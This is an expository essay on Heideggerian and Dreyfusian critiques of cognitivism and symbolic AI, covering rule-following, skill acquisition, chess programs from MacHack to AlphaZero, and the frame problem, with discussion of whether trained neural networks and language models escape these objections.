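# Heideggerian critiques of cognitivism and whether machine learning escapes them

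## Cognitivism and Heidegger's account of everyday activity

Cognitivism is the view that thinking is the rule-governed processing of representations, which are inner states that stand for something, can be right or wrong about it, and guide behaviour on that basis. The view took hold in psychology and artificial intelligence in the 1950s, and for some decades most AI researchers tried to build machines that worked this way. From 1965 on, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that cognitivism was wrong about people and would mislead anyone who built machines based on it. He held that intelligence rests on skilled involvement in a world that already matters to the person acting in it. He drew much of his argument from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), whose best-known examples come from the carpenter's workshop. Most current AI systems get their abilities from training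 and not from rules written by programmers, so it is an open question how many of Dreyfus's objections still apply to them.

### Thinking as symbol manipulation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of cognitivism, gave the programme its boldest statement in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, will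 turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology and granted that it could be false.

A toy program shows what they had in mind. Suppose a programmer stores two facts and one rule:

- IS-A (H1, HAMMER)
- USED-FOR (HAMMER, DRIVING-NAILS)
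- If IS-A (x, y) and USED-FOR (y, z), then add USED-FOR (x, z).

The program searches its store for expressions that fit the rule's conditions. It finds that H1 can stand in for x, HAMMER for y and DRIVING-NAILS for z, and it writes a new expression, USED-FOR (H1, DRIVING-NAILS). The program has inferred a fact that the programmer never typed. With a few more rules and a stored goal, it could select H1 for a job that needs nails driven. The procedure doesn't depend on what a hammer is. If Q47 replaced HAMMER throughout, the program would follow the same steps. The rules operate on a symbol's form, and its meaning plays no direct part. The philosopher of technology Philip Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes this as a basic assumption of symbolic AI, the branch of AI that works with explicit symbols and rules written by programmers.

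The philosopher John Haugeland, who later nicknamed symbolic AI "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, gives a good explanation of cognitivism's appeal in *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981). He begins with formal systems, which are games with definite tokens, a starting position and a set of allowed moves. In peg solitaire, for example, nothing outside the board affects the game. Politics and courtship are different, he remarks, because almost anything could turn out to be relevant. The difficulty of finding what is relevant without checking everything is now known as the frame problem. A computer is a formal system that makes its own moves. Haugeland's example is a chess machine, which follows the rules of chess and various rules of thumb. Its decisions cause physical events on a screen, yet nobody suspects it of having an immaterial soul or a little person inside who does the thinking. If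 chess machines raise no puzzle about how reasoning can move matter, perhaps people need not raise one either.

Haugeland's definition of cognitivism is wider than the symbol system hypothesis. In *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, Haugeland (1978) describes it roughly as the position that only internal cognitive processes, "rational thought in a very broad sense", can explain intelligent behaviour. These explanations treat inner states as meaningful and, unlike those in physics, do not take the form of equations. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, accepted the label. He wrote in *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1978) that the paper had "convinced me that I have long been a cognitivist", though he would not extend the approach to all mental phenomena. The wider definition matters for machine learning because a trained network that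 contains no rules written by a programmer might well fall outside the symbol system hypothesis but still fall under cognitivism, if its inner states stand for things and guide what it does.

### The hammer

Heidegger published his main work in 1927, long before cognitivism. He was criticizing an older picture, which he found in Descartes, in which knowledge connects a mind to a separate world of objects with measurable properties. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus trace cognitivism back to Descartes too. They argue that he already assumed that understanding consists in forming and manipulating representations built from simple elements, and that Newell and Simon turned this assumption into an empirical claim with a research programme.

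Heidegger starts instead from everyday activity. A carpenter who is hammering without trouble attends to the thing she is making and does not notice the hammer as an object of a certain length and weight. *Being and Time* holds that a tool has to "withdraw" in this way to be fully a tool. Heidegger's term for how the hammer shows up in smooth use is ready-to-hand. He argues that such activity has its own kind of sight, which he calls circumspection. The carpenter keeps the whole job in view without staring at any part of it. Looking harder at the hammer's outward appearance would tell her less about it as a hammer than using it does.

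When the hammer's head works loose, the nails run out or a plank lies in the way, she notices things, but still as trouble with the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* (2011) gives the example of a driver with a puncture, who encounters a damaged tyre rather than a lump of rubber with a certain mass. Heidegger's translators point out in a note to *Being and Time* that only one of his kinds of breakdown leaves a person facing things that are "just present-at-hand and no more". This is the kind in which something needed is missing, as when a hammer lies unused for lack of nails.

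Heidegger uses "present-at-hand" for how a thing shows up when someone looks at it as an object with properties. A carpenter who says that a hammer is too heavy may mean that she wants another one, while a physicist who says that it is heavy may mean that it has a certain weight. For the physicist, Heidegger argues, "too heavy" no longer means anything, because there is nothing for the hammer to be too heavy for. The hammer also loses its place, since a tool belongs somewhere, such as on its hook or within reach, but an object in physics has only a position, and no position matters more than any other.

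The physicist leaves out the hammer's place in a network of purposes, as well as the carpenter's feelings about it. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening boards, and fastened boards keep out the weather for somebody who needs shelter. Heidegger thinks this chain always ends in some way of being a person, such as being a carpenter or a parent. The chain also branches, since hammers can pull out nails too, which helps with dismantling wardrobes and moving house. Without these relations, an object of the same shape and weight would not be a hammer. This is why Heidegger says that, strictly, there "is" no such thing as *an* equipment. Other people are part of the network from the start. The shoemaker cuts the shoe for a wearer, and an unfamiliar boat on the shore still belongs to somebody.

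Heidegger calls such a network a world. In the chapter *Being-in-the-World in General as the Basic State of Dasein*, he introduces being-in-the-world as the human way of existing, in which a person is involved with a familiar, meaningful world before any detached observation of it. "Dasein" is his word for the kind of being that humans are, and he hyphenates "being-in-the-world" because he regards the phenomenon as a single whole. The "in" means familiarity, as in "at home in Chicago", and has little to do with location. Things matter to a person who is in a world in this sense, and Heidegger traces this to what he calls care, a person's concern with their own existence.

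### Why he puts detached knowing second

A cognitivist could accept all of this as a description of how hammering feels. But Heidegger makes the stronger claim that detached knowing depends on involvement, and he gives at least two arguments for it.

People are ordinarily busy with things, and *Being and Time* treats observation as a reduced form of that involvement. To look at something purely for its properties, a person must first hold back from producing and manipulating, which leaves "just tarrying alongside". A scientist is still involved in the world she observes, since she has instruments, a method and reasons for caring about the answer. Similarly, Heidegger says that we first hear a creaking wagon or a motorcycle, and that it takes an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. For the cognitivist, the noise comes first and the mind works out the motorcycle from it.

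This argument is fairly convincing about adult human beings but weaker as a claim about knowers in general. People arrive at detached observation by holding back from something else, but it does not follow that every knower must. A machine might start with detached observation.

The other argument applies directly to the toy program. We might start with bare objects and try to recover the world of the workshop by adding what Heidegger calls value-predicates, such as "is useful for driving nails". USED-FOR (H1, DRIVING-NAILS) is one such addition. Heidegger replies that each addition is one more property of an object, so however many we add, we get a longer list of present-at-hand facts, not a hammer that someone is at home with.

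The 2011 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry judges the argument incomplete at best, and I think rightly. The argument doesn't show why a hammer's role in a job can't be a definite property that it has in that context. The network of such roles is so large and interconnected that writing them all down would be incredibly hard, but that doesn't make it impossible. Dreyfus tried to repair the argument on Heidegger's behalf by claiming that predicates express knowledge *that* something is so, while the carpenter's familiarity is knowledge of *how* to do something, and no amount of the first adds up to the second. Many philosophers reject that last step, and much of the later dispute about rules and skill is about whether it holds.

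### Dreyfus and his Heidegger

In the early 1960s Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT, where, as Brey recounts, his students told him that the computer had made his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, which was then supporting Newell and Simon, and RAND hired Hubert as a consultant to assess their work. In the resulting report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he granted that their programs solved certain kinds of problem but denied that they had shed any light on intelligence. RAND released it in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections. That same year Simon predicted that by 1985 computers would be able to do any task a human being could.

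The book-length version, *What Computers Can't Do*, followed in 1972. Dreyfus and his brother published *Mind Over Machine*, on human expertise, in 1986. In 1992 Dreyfus revised the 1972 book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, by which time he also had to address neural networks. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007) criticized his own allies, researchers who had tried to build machines on Heidegger's ideas, for not going far enough. An objection made in 1972 to rule-based programs may have little force against the systems of later decades.

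According to Brey, Dreyfus found three assumptions behind symbolic AI. The psychological assumption is that people think by applying formal rules to symbols. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can capture everything people know, even if people don't use those rules. The ontological assumption is that reality, so far as we can know it, consists of separate and definite elements. Someone who rejects the psychological assumption can still hope to build an intelligent machine based on the epistemological one, so Dreyfus had to attack both.

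Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger is one of several. In *Being-in-the-World*, his commentary on Division I of *Being and Time*, the part on everyday activity, Dreyfus (1991) gives the central place to skilled coping, meaning practised activity that responds to a situation without deliberation. Some scholars object to that emphasis. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* reports their view that what Heidegger calls understanding is seeing things in terms of possibilities, and that skilled know-how is only its best example. Carleton Christensen goes further, arguing that Heidegger denied that our access to the world is always theoretical but never denied that it always depends on representations. If Christensen is right, the attack on representation comes from Dreyfus rather than Heidegger.

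Dreyfus also drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French philosopher of perception, for his account of the body. Heidegger says almost nothing about the body; he remarks that it "hides a whole problematic of its own." "Heideggerian" is therefore a loose label for the critique, and its arguments have to be judged on their merits, regardless of whose reading of Heidegger is correct.

### Machines that get their abilities from training

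Symbolic AI competed with neural networks from the start. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which learned to sort patterns from examples. He thought it was easier to specify a physical system and then investigate what it could do than to describe intelligent behaviour in advance. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a symbolic AI laboratory at MIT, published a mathematical critique of perceptrons in 1969, and by 1970 funding for neural networks had disappeared. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that the critique proved its results only for single-layer networks but gave the impression of having settled the matter for all networks. Neural networks returned in the 1980s, and deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, now dominates AI.

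A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each number by the strength (or "weight") of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Suppose an engineer wants a network to pick out photographs of hammers. The brightness of every pixel goes in at one end, and a single number comes out at the other, which ought to be near 1 for a hammer and near 0 for anything else. At first the weights are random and the output is useless. Training compares the output with the right answer, measures the error *E*, and then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would change *E*. This calculation is back-propagation. Every weight *w* then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

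*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. After the network has trained on many photographs, the error is low. The engineer then tries pictures that were not in the training data to see how the network generalises. Nobody specifies what the "hidden" units in the middle layers respond to, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus stress that these units may, but need not, pick out features that a human would recognise.

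The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is a kind of network that suits text especially well. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention calculates how much each token should draw on each of the others and blends in their numbers in those proportions. In "she put down the hammer because it was too heavy", the numbers for "it" can take a good deal from those for "hammer". A language model is a deep network, nowadays almost always a transformer, that developers train to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, based only on the tokens so far. The right answer is the token that actually follows in the text, so the training data can run to trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions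 or complete tasks.

Part of that further training is often reinforcement learning, in which the system isn't given right answers. It tries something and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. An engineer could train a simulated robot arm to hammer this way, with a reward that increases as the nail goes down. The arm would flail at first. For a language model, the reward may come from people's ratings of its answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program it wrote runs correctly.

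No one types in USED-FOR (HAMMER, DRIVING-NAILS) in any of these procedures. It is harder to say whether training produces something inside the network that serves the same function, and the answer determines how far such systems depart from cognitivism.

### Performance and understanding

This literature contains two claims that need different evidence. The performance claim is that a machine without a world will fail at certain tasks. The constitutive claim is that whatever such a machine achieves, it does not thereby understand. These labels are this report's own, not Dreyfus's or his opponents', and each later section tests both claims.

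Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about performance. They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. Early AI researchers also supposed that a programmed computer could have genuine intelligence, much as, in Brey's comparison, a diamond made in a laboratory is a genuine diamond. Someone who accepts that a computer could behave this way but denies that it would be genuinely intelligent is making the constitutive claim.

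A single machine that does the supposedly impossible task refutes the performance claim, provided that the machine has no world. A defender can reply that training on human writing, or having a robot's body, gave the machine a world. That may be true, but the defender then needs a test for having a world other than success at the task. Otherwise no machine's success could count against the claim.

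The constitutive claim has the opposite weakness, because no test score counts against it. Its defenders therefore need to explain what understanding requires, and they can't simply say that it is whatever humans do. A stone is a diamond if its carbon atoms have a particular crystal arrangement, whether it comes from a mine or a laboratory, but there is no agreed equivalent for understanding. Heidegger's point about value-predicates shows how someone could reject one claim and keep the other. A program with enough predicates might choose the right hammer every time, and he could still deny that it had ever encountered one.

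## Rules and skilled know-how

Symbolic AI depended on the idea that following rules can reproduce whatever a skilled person does. Dreyfus argued that no skill consists entirely of following rules, and that experts have mostly stopped using them. Both claims bear on machine learning because a trained network also works without hand-written rules.

### Four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) tried to explain why AI researchers stayed optimistic while their programs stalled. He blamed the three assumptions that Brey discusses and a biological one, that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches. Neurons do fire in an all-or-nothing way, but Dreyfus pointed out that this doesn't make the brain digital. If the firing rate carries the information, the brain works with a continuous quantity, as a slide rule does. This matters little,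 though, because Dreyfus himself noted that a digital brain might be a tangle of randomly connected neurons that follows no program, and a machine could presumably be intelligent without working like a brain.

Newell and Simon supported the psychological assumption, that people think by rules, by comparing a program's steps with what a person said aloud while solving the same problem. They reported a complete match apart from five exceptions. Dreyfus replied that Galileo would not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That is harsh, since few theories in psychology fit one person's transcript so closely. He made a better point by asking what the rules would have to be. Suppose someone asks you to pick out a red square. You might count the sides of each shape, and perhaps there is a procedure for finding a side, but what instructions would you follow to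 tell red from blue? A cognitivist can say the instructions are unconscious. Dreyfus couldn't disprove this, but he could fairly ask what evidence there was for it apart from the theory.

The epistemological assumption is harder to attack, because behaviour can fit a rule that nobody follows. Differential equations describe how the planets move, though the planets do not solve them. A cyclist keeps his balance by shifting his weight. An observer could describe the result with a rule the cyclist has never heard of, that he rides along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. An AI researcher needs only rules of this kind, so long as a computer can use them to produce the behaviour.

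Dreyfus's main counterexample is language. If two people are discussing promising authors and one says "The idea is in the pen", the other notices that the phrase is odd and still gets the point. A program with rules about which objects fit into which kinds of pen would have to reject the sentence or guess. A programmer could add a rule for this case, but speakers could break that one too and count on the context to make themselves understood. Dreyfus admitted that this is only a feeling we have about language and might be mistaken. Current language models interpret such phrases easily, which refutes any claim that computers can't, but not the claim that hand-written rules can't.

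McCarthy's work illustrates the ontological assumption, that the world comes in separate and definite elements. He treated a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant, and wrote "I am at home" as a formula about such a state. Dreyfus objected that a man can be at home while in the backyard, and can stand inside a house he owns without being at home, because his furniture hasn't arrived. Being at home therefore isn't a matter of where a body is. This works against purely physical descriptions, but McCarthy could have added ownership, furniture and so on to his formulas. Dreyfus's case against the ontological assumption largely depends on whether such additions ever come to an end, which is a question about relevance.

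### The regress of rules

The most general argument in the book, which Dreyfus took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that skilled behaviour can't consist entirely in following rules. A carpenter might have the rule "hammer in any nail that sticks out". To apply it, she has to recognise that a nail sticks out by accident and isn't there to hang a coat on. If she did this by following another rule, such as "a nail at head height by a door is for coats", she would need a further rule to recognise the exceptions to that one, and so on. Since carpenters do manage to hammer in nails, they must at some point apply a rule without following a further rule for applying it.

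The argument is valid, but it establishes only that something other than rule-following makes rule-following possible. Dreyfus takes this to be skill, which people acquire by growing up among others who share their practices, but in a computer it is a mechanism. When the toy program matches USED-FOR (HAMMER, DRIVING-NAILS) to its rule, it needs no second rule for matching, because the circuits simply respond to patterns of voltage. Dreyfus accepted this, giving the examples of holes in punched cards and dots in a television picture, to which a machine responds directly.

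The argument does remove one reason for cognitivism. If some behaviour needs no instructions, nobody can insist that unconscious instructions must lie behind a chess master's moves or a cyclist's balance, though such instructions may still be involved.

Dreyfus argued that dots are not enough. Each dot means nothing alone, the rule for grouping it with others depends on the context, and the machine has to work out the context from the dots as well. The same regress appears in the frame problem. He concluded that nobody could prove in advance that a machine could reassemble the dots into a whole. That was reasonable in 1972, but deep networks have since shown that this is often possible, since they can recognise objects in photographs taking only pixels as input. It is not obvious that this counts against Dreyfus, who was talking about explicit rules.

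The philosopher Bernard Williams found a different gap when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1973. Dreyfus says the regress stops at facts about human life, in that people just "catch on" to some things and not to others. Williams agreed that such facts exist but saw no reason to think they are inexplicable. If we could explain them, even roughly, we might be able to build a machine that had them or something good enough.

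### From novice to expert

The brothers also described five stages that people go through as they become skilled, and chess is their favourite illustration. They set out this account in *Mind Over Machine* and returned to it in light of neural networks in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992).

A novice chess player learns rules about features that she can pick out without understanding the game. For instance, each piece has a numerical value, and she should exchange pieces when she gains more value than she loses. An advanced beginner starts to notice things that no rule defines exactly, such as a weakness on the king's side. There are soon too many of these to keep track of, so a competent player chooses a plan, such as attacking the king, and attends to whatever bears on it. Because she chose the plan, she also feels responsible if it fails. A proficient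 player doesn't need to choose a plan, because experience lets her see at a glance that the king's side is what matters, but she still has to work out what to do about it. An expert also sees what matters, but Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus write that "the right move just pops into his head".

On the Dreyfus brothers' view, a player stops using the rules as she improves, rather than following them unconsciously. Going back to them would make her play halting and clumsy. They believed that early instruction still shapes how experience later changes the brain, but that nobody could find the beginner's rules there.

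Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tested whether a strong chess player needs conscious calculation to find good moves. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers that he heard at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own, which suggests that a strong player can find good moves with little conscious calculation. But the test involved only one player and a weaker opponent, and it didn't measure how much better he would have played without the adding.

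The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy (2009) accepted that experts often find good moves quickly and can't say how, but they rejected the Dreyfus brothers' explanation. They saw little evidence that learners pass through distinct stages, and they argued that the account neglects the analysis that experts do. In their own theory, a chess player stores a very large number of familiar patterns of pieces, some with open slots for details that vary from game to game. Recognising a pattern brings a promising move to mind, which the player then checks by looking ahead. Gobet had worked with Herbert Simon, who by this time explained expertise mainly by memory for tens of thousands of situations. The brothers had objected that Simon's version doesn't explain what makes a new position similar to an old one. That is a real difficulty, but their own appeal to changes in the brain doesn't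 explain similarity either.

Direct evidence also shows that thinking helps. In a 2012 study, psychologists including Anders Ericsson asked chess players to think aloud about a position for five minutes. The move a player settled on was on average better than the first one they mentioned, for both stronger and weaker players. The Dreyfus brothers had allowed that experts deliberate when they have time, but said that they mostly question whether their past experience fits the case or whether they have overlooked another way of seeing it. Chess players also calculate sequences of moves, much as the older theories said. So intuition probably supplies the candidate moves, and at the highest level calculation still decides between them.

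Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* that the idea of effortless expertise is mistaken more generally. Its supporters often cite experiments in which skilled golfers or footballers do worse when they attend to their own movements. Montero replies that the experimenters make them attend to the wrong things. An experienced footballer doesn't normally keep track of which side of her foot last touched the ball, so we learn little about the thinking she does in a match by distracting her with this. Montero adds that dancers and athletes often describe thinking hard while they perform. Their reports aren't conclusive, since people can misdescribe their own performance, but the same worry applies to the reports the brothers relied on.

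### Dreyfus and McDowell

In 2005 Dreyfus accused the philosopher John McDowell of falling for a "Myth of the Mental". McDowell holds that concepts and reasons are at work throughout human perception and action. Dreyfus thought this was true only of people who had stepped back from what they were doing. His example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could no longer make an easy throw to first base when he had time to think, but could still make harder throws when he didn't. Dreyfus concluded that thinking destroys skilled coping and so can't be part of it.

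McDowell replied that Dreyfus himself held a myth, that reason is always detached. Using a concept doesn't require reflecting on it. A person asked why she is doing something can usually answer straight away, without observing herself and drawing a conclusion. For McDowell, this shows that she was already acting for reasons. Knoblauch's trouble began when he started to monitor his arm, which shows that monitoring interferes with throwing, but not that his earlier throws involved no concepts.

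Dreyfus and McDowell also disagreed about chess played at a few seconds a move. Dreyfus thought that a master, asked about a move, might be able to say only that the position called for it. McDowell thought this was already a reason. It is a fairly thin reason, but I don't think Dreyfus had a good answer, since he wanted masters to be responding to something about the position. The dispute is less damaging to Dreyfus's critique of symbolic AI than it might seem, because McDowell's concepts are not inner rules, and a person can act for a reason without first going through a procedure.

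### What AI researchers and Williams replied

Critics began replying to Dreyfus well before his 1972 book, and some were rude. Seymour Papert answered Dreyfus's early papers in a 1968 MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. Dreyfus had argued that digital computers would have trouble controlling a robot's body. Papert took this to mean that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong, and called it the best of the difficulties Dreyfus raised. The memo's chapter "Liars?" deals with Dreyfus's suggestions that Simon had hidden his own failures. *What Can Computers Do Now?*, a 2024 retrospective by Schuering and Schmid, describes the memo as a harsh rebuttal that questioned whether Dreyfus's project was legitimate.

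McCarthy (1986) was calmer in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, where he said that the Dreyfus brothers' history of AI was approximately correct as far as it went. He added that his own programme for giving computers common sense had looked difficult when he proposed it in 1958, so he had always thought that AI would probably be a hard scientific problem. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers were overconfident, at least in McCarthy's own case, but it doesn't address the claim that common sense is the wrong sort of thing to write down as facts and rules.

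Williams's reply was the most careful. Dreyfus had listed abilities that he thought people need to solve problems and computers lack, such as telling the essential from the inessential and "zeroing in" on a promising approach. Williams pointed out that telling the essential from the inessential is a large part of what solving a problem *is*, rather than a special human method for doing it, so saying that machines can't do it only repeats the claim that they can't solve problems. Zeroing in might instead mean an experience in which the parts of a problem seem to rearrange themselves. Perhaps no machine could have that experience, but Dreyfus had given no reason to think that a machine needs it.

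Williams also thought that Dreyfus concluded too quickly that, because human abilities are intertwined, nobody could reproduce one of them alone. Animals manage with less than a whole human world, and a machine that matched a simpler animal would already be a triumph.

In a letter to the same paper, Dreyfus conceded that the failures of AI so far did not prove that intelligent machines were impossible. He put the burden on optimists to show how human context "can either be ignored or programmed". A machine might also learn that context, a possibility Dreyfus had considered in the book when he asked whether a computer could start like a child and work its way up. He doubted it because research on children suggested to him that learning requires the same grasp of context as mature intelligence.

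### The chess record

Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the program he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Dreyfus emphasized such episodes, and wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess." In 1967 he lost to MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. His opponents were delighted, and the writer Alvin Toffler reported that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had only described the programs of 1965.

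Dreyfus was nevertheless pessimistic. By 1972 he thought that MacHack had stopped improving, and that this was "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers. He accepted that chess is completely formal, so a program could in principle play it perfectly, but there are too many possibilities to search in practice. Williams calculated that even in draughts, with five possible moves a turn, looking twenty moves ahead means considering more sequences than there are microseconds in a year. Programs therefore need shortcuts. Dreyfus thought that human masters use a sense of which parts of the board are promising or threatening, and that nobody knew how to program such a sense. He said that how far programs could get without it was an empirical question.

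In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them using features that its programmers had built in with help from grandmasters. It had little like a master's feel for the board. Its win confirms Williams's point that a machine can solve a problem without solving it in our way. The win also refutes the performance claim for chess, but not Dreyfus's account of human players, who don't examine 200 million positions a second.

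DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no advice about strategy, and it learned by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out moves worth considering and estimates who is winning, and a search then follows up the promising moves. In its first published match, against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's evaluations, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games without searching ahead.

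A computer can have something that works like a master's sense of the board, and can rely on almost nothing else. In 1992 the Dreyfus brothers argued that a network would have to progress from rules and facts to more holistic responses, as they thought human learners do. But AlphaZero never had a novice stage in which somebody told it what a knight is worth.

### Whether a trained network follows rules

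Still, Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested in 1988 that neural networks might show Heidegger was right that people behave intelligently in the world without having a theory of it. They gave the example of a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years. She may come to know what to do in a vast number of particular cases without ever learning principles about how water behaves, and this is what they meant by know-how.

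An obvious objection is that a computer running a neural network also follows rules at every step, both in its arithmetic and in the way training changes the weights. If following rules was the problem with symbolic AI, deep learning seems to have the same problem.

Dreyfus had already drawn the distinction he needed in 1972, when he discussed a different kind of machine. He considered a container of chemicals that performs a task, such as detecting a change in a surface's texture, by settling into equilibrium. We could write equations for the chemistry and solve them on a digital computer. The computer would then be processing information about the chemicals, not about the texture, and the simulation wouldn't show that the chemicals had been taking logical steps. Similarly, a chess player who explained a move by describing her brain chemistry might be telling the truth, but she wouldn't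 be describing her thinking.

The distinction carries over to networks fairly well. The toy program's rule is about tools and their uses, and someone who reads it learns something about hammers. The rules that run a network are about numbers and weights, and would be the same if engineers had trained it on cats. Any knowledge about hammers is in the values of the weights, and nobody put it there as a statement, so in this sense deep learning is know-how without rules.

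Unlike a planet, a computer running a neural network does execute instructions, but Dreyfus's point is that they are not about the task. He and his brother also considered a version of the suggestion that rules about the task are hidden in the weights. They admitted that we can always describe each unit in a trained network as detecting some feature, if we are willing to invent names for very odd features. But they denied that these features amount to a theory of the task, because training the network on one more example could change what a unit detects. This is a weak reason, since scientists also change their theories in light of new examples without concluding that they never had a theory. Looking inside a particular network is a better way to settle whether it contains something like rules.

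Despite the title of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus's argument about rules was not an argument against computers as such. He accepted that the nervous system obeys physical laws and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate any process those laws describe. He denied only that such a simulation would show that human thinking consists of rules about the world. He did suggest that simulating a brain in physical detail might be impossible in practice, citing Hans Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. But such a limit threatens methods whose computation grows exponentially, such as searching every line of play in chess, whereas the computation needed to run a neural network grows roughly in proportion to its number of connections.

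Williams thought Dreyfus had conceded more than he noticed. If we understood an artificial organism well enough to build it, we would know which features of its structure produced its behaviour, and Williams saw no reason in principle why a digital machine couldn't have a model of that structure. A trained network fits this possibility even though it isn't a model of anybody's brain. The regress and the stages of skill therefore give us no reason to expect a network to fail at a task.

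They also don't settle whether a network that succeeds has a person's know-how. Oddly, Dreyfus's picture of the expert is more favourable to the machine than McDowell's. If a master simply responds to the board, and her reasons come afterwards if at all, the chess transformer's inability to explain its moves is no sign that it lacks her skill. If McDowell is right, it lacks part of her skill, which includes being able to say why she moved.

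## Relevance and the frame problem

Dreyfus doubted that anyone could ever finish adding context to a program. AI researchers had already met a smaller version of this problem. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe the effects of actions in logic, and found that they also had to state the many things each action leaves unchanged. They called this the frame problem. Philosophers later used the name for the much larger problem of how any thinking system finds what is relevant without checking everything it knows.

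### What an action leaves unchanged

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan illustrates the original problem with two rules:

- After the action Paint(x, c), object x has the colour c.
- After the action Move(x, p), object x is at the place p.

If a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, anyone would say that the object is now blue and in the garden. Rules that state only what each action changes imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add that an object keeps its colour when the robot moves it and stays where it is when the robot paints it. Logicians call such statements frame axioms.

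The problem is that a program needs so many frame axioms. If there are 10 actions and 20 properties, and each action changes 2 properties, then 20 of the 200 pairs of an action and a property involve a change. Each of the other 180 pairs needs an axiom saying that the action doesn't change the property. With 20 actions and 40 properties, the number of axioms rises to 760 if each action still changes 2 properties.

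Logicians wanted to replace all of these with one default, that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this default, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, whereas the default has to give way when we learn that the robot moved the object into a pot of paint. McCarthy and others therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. These logics could still allow unintended conclusions. In the "Yale shooting problem" of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man called Fred. A simple default of least change allows the conclusion that Fred dies, but it also allows a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives, because both stories contain the same number of unexpected changes.

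In 1991 Raymond Reiter found a tidier method, which uses one axiom for each property to list everything that can change it. An object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action didn't paint it another colour. In the example, 20 such axioms replace the 180. Shanahan judges that logicians have more or less solved the problem in this narrow form. Reiter's method works only if the programmer knows in advance everything that can change an object's colour, an assumption that is reasonable for a warehouse program but much less so for ordinary life.

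### The bomb on the wagon

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the larger problem with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The robot had the bomb's location in its memory but did not infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot labels consequences as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones, when it blows up too.

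A programmer might tell the robot to revise only the facts its action directly concerns. Most symbolic programs did something like this. In Shanahan's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the robot's memory is now wrong. Relevance also depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf underneath is clear.

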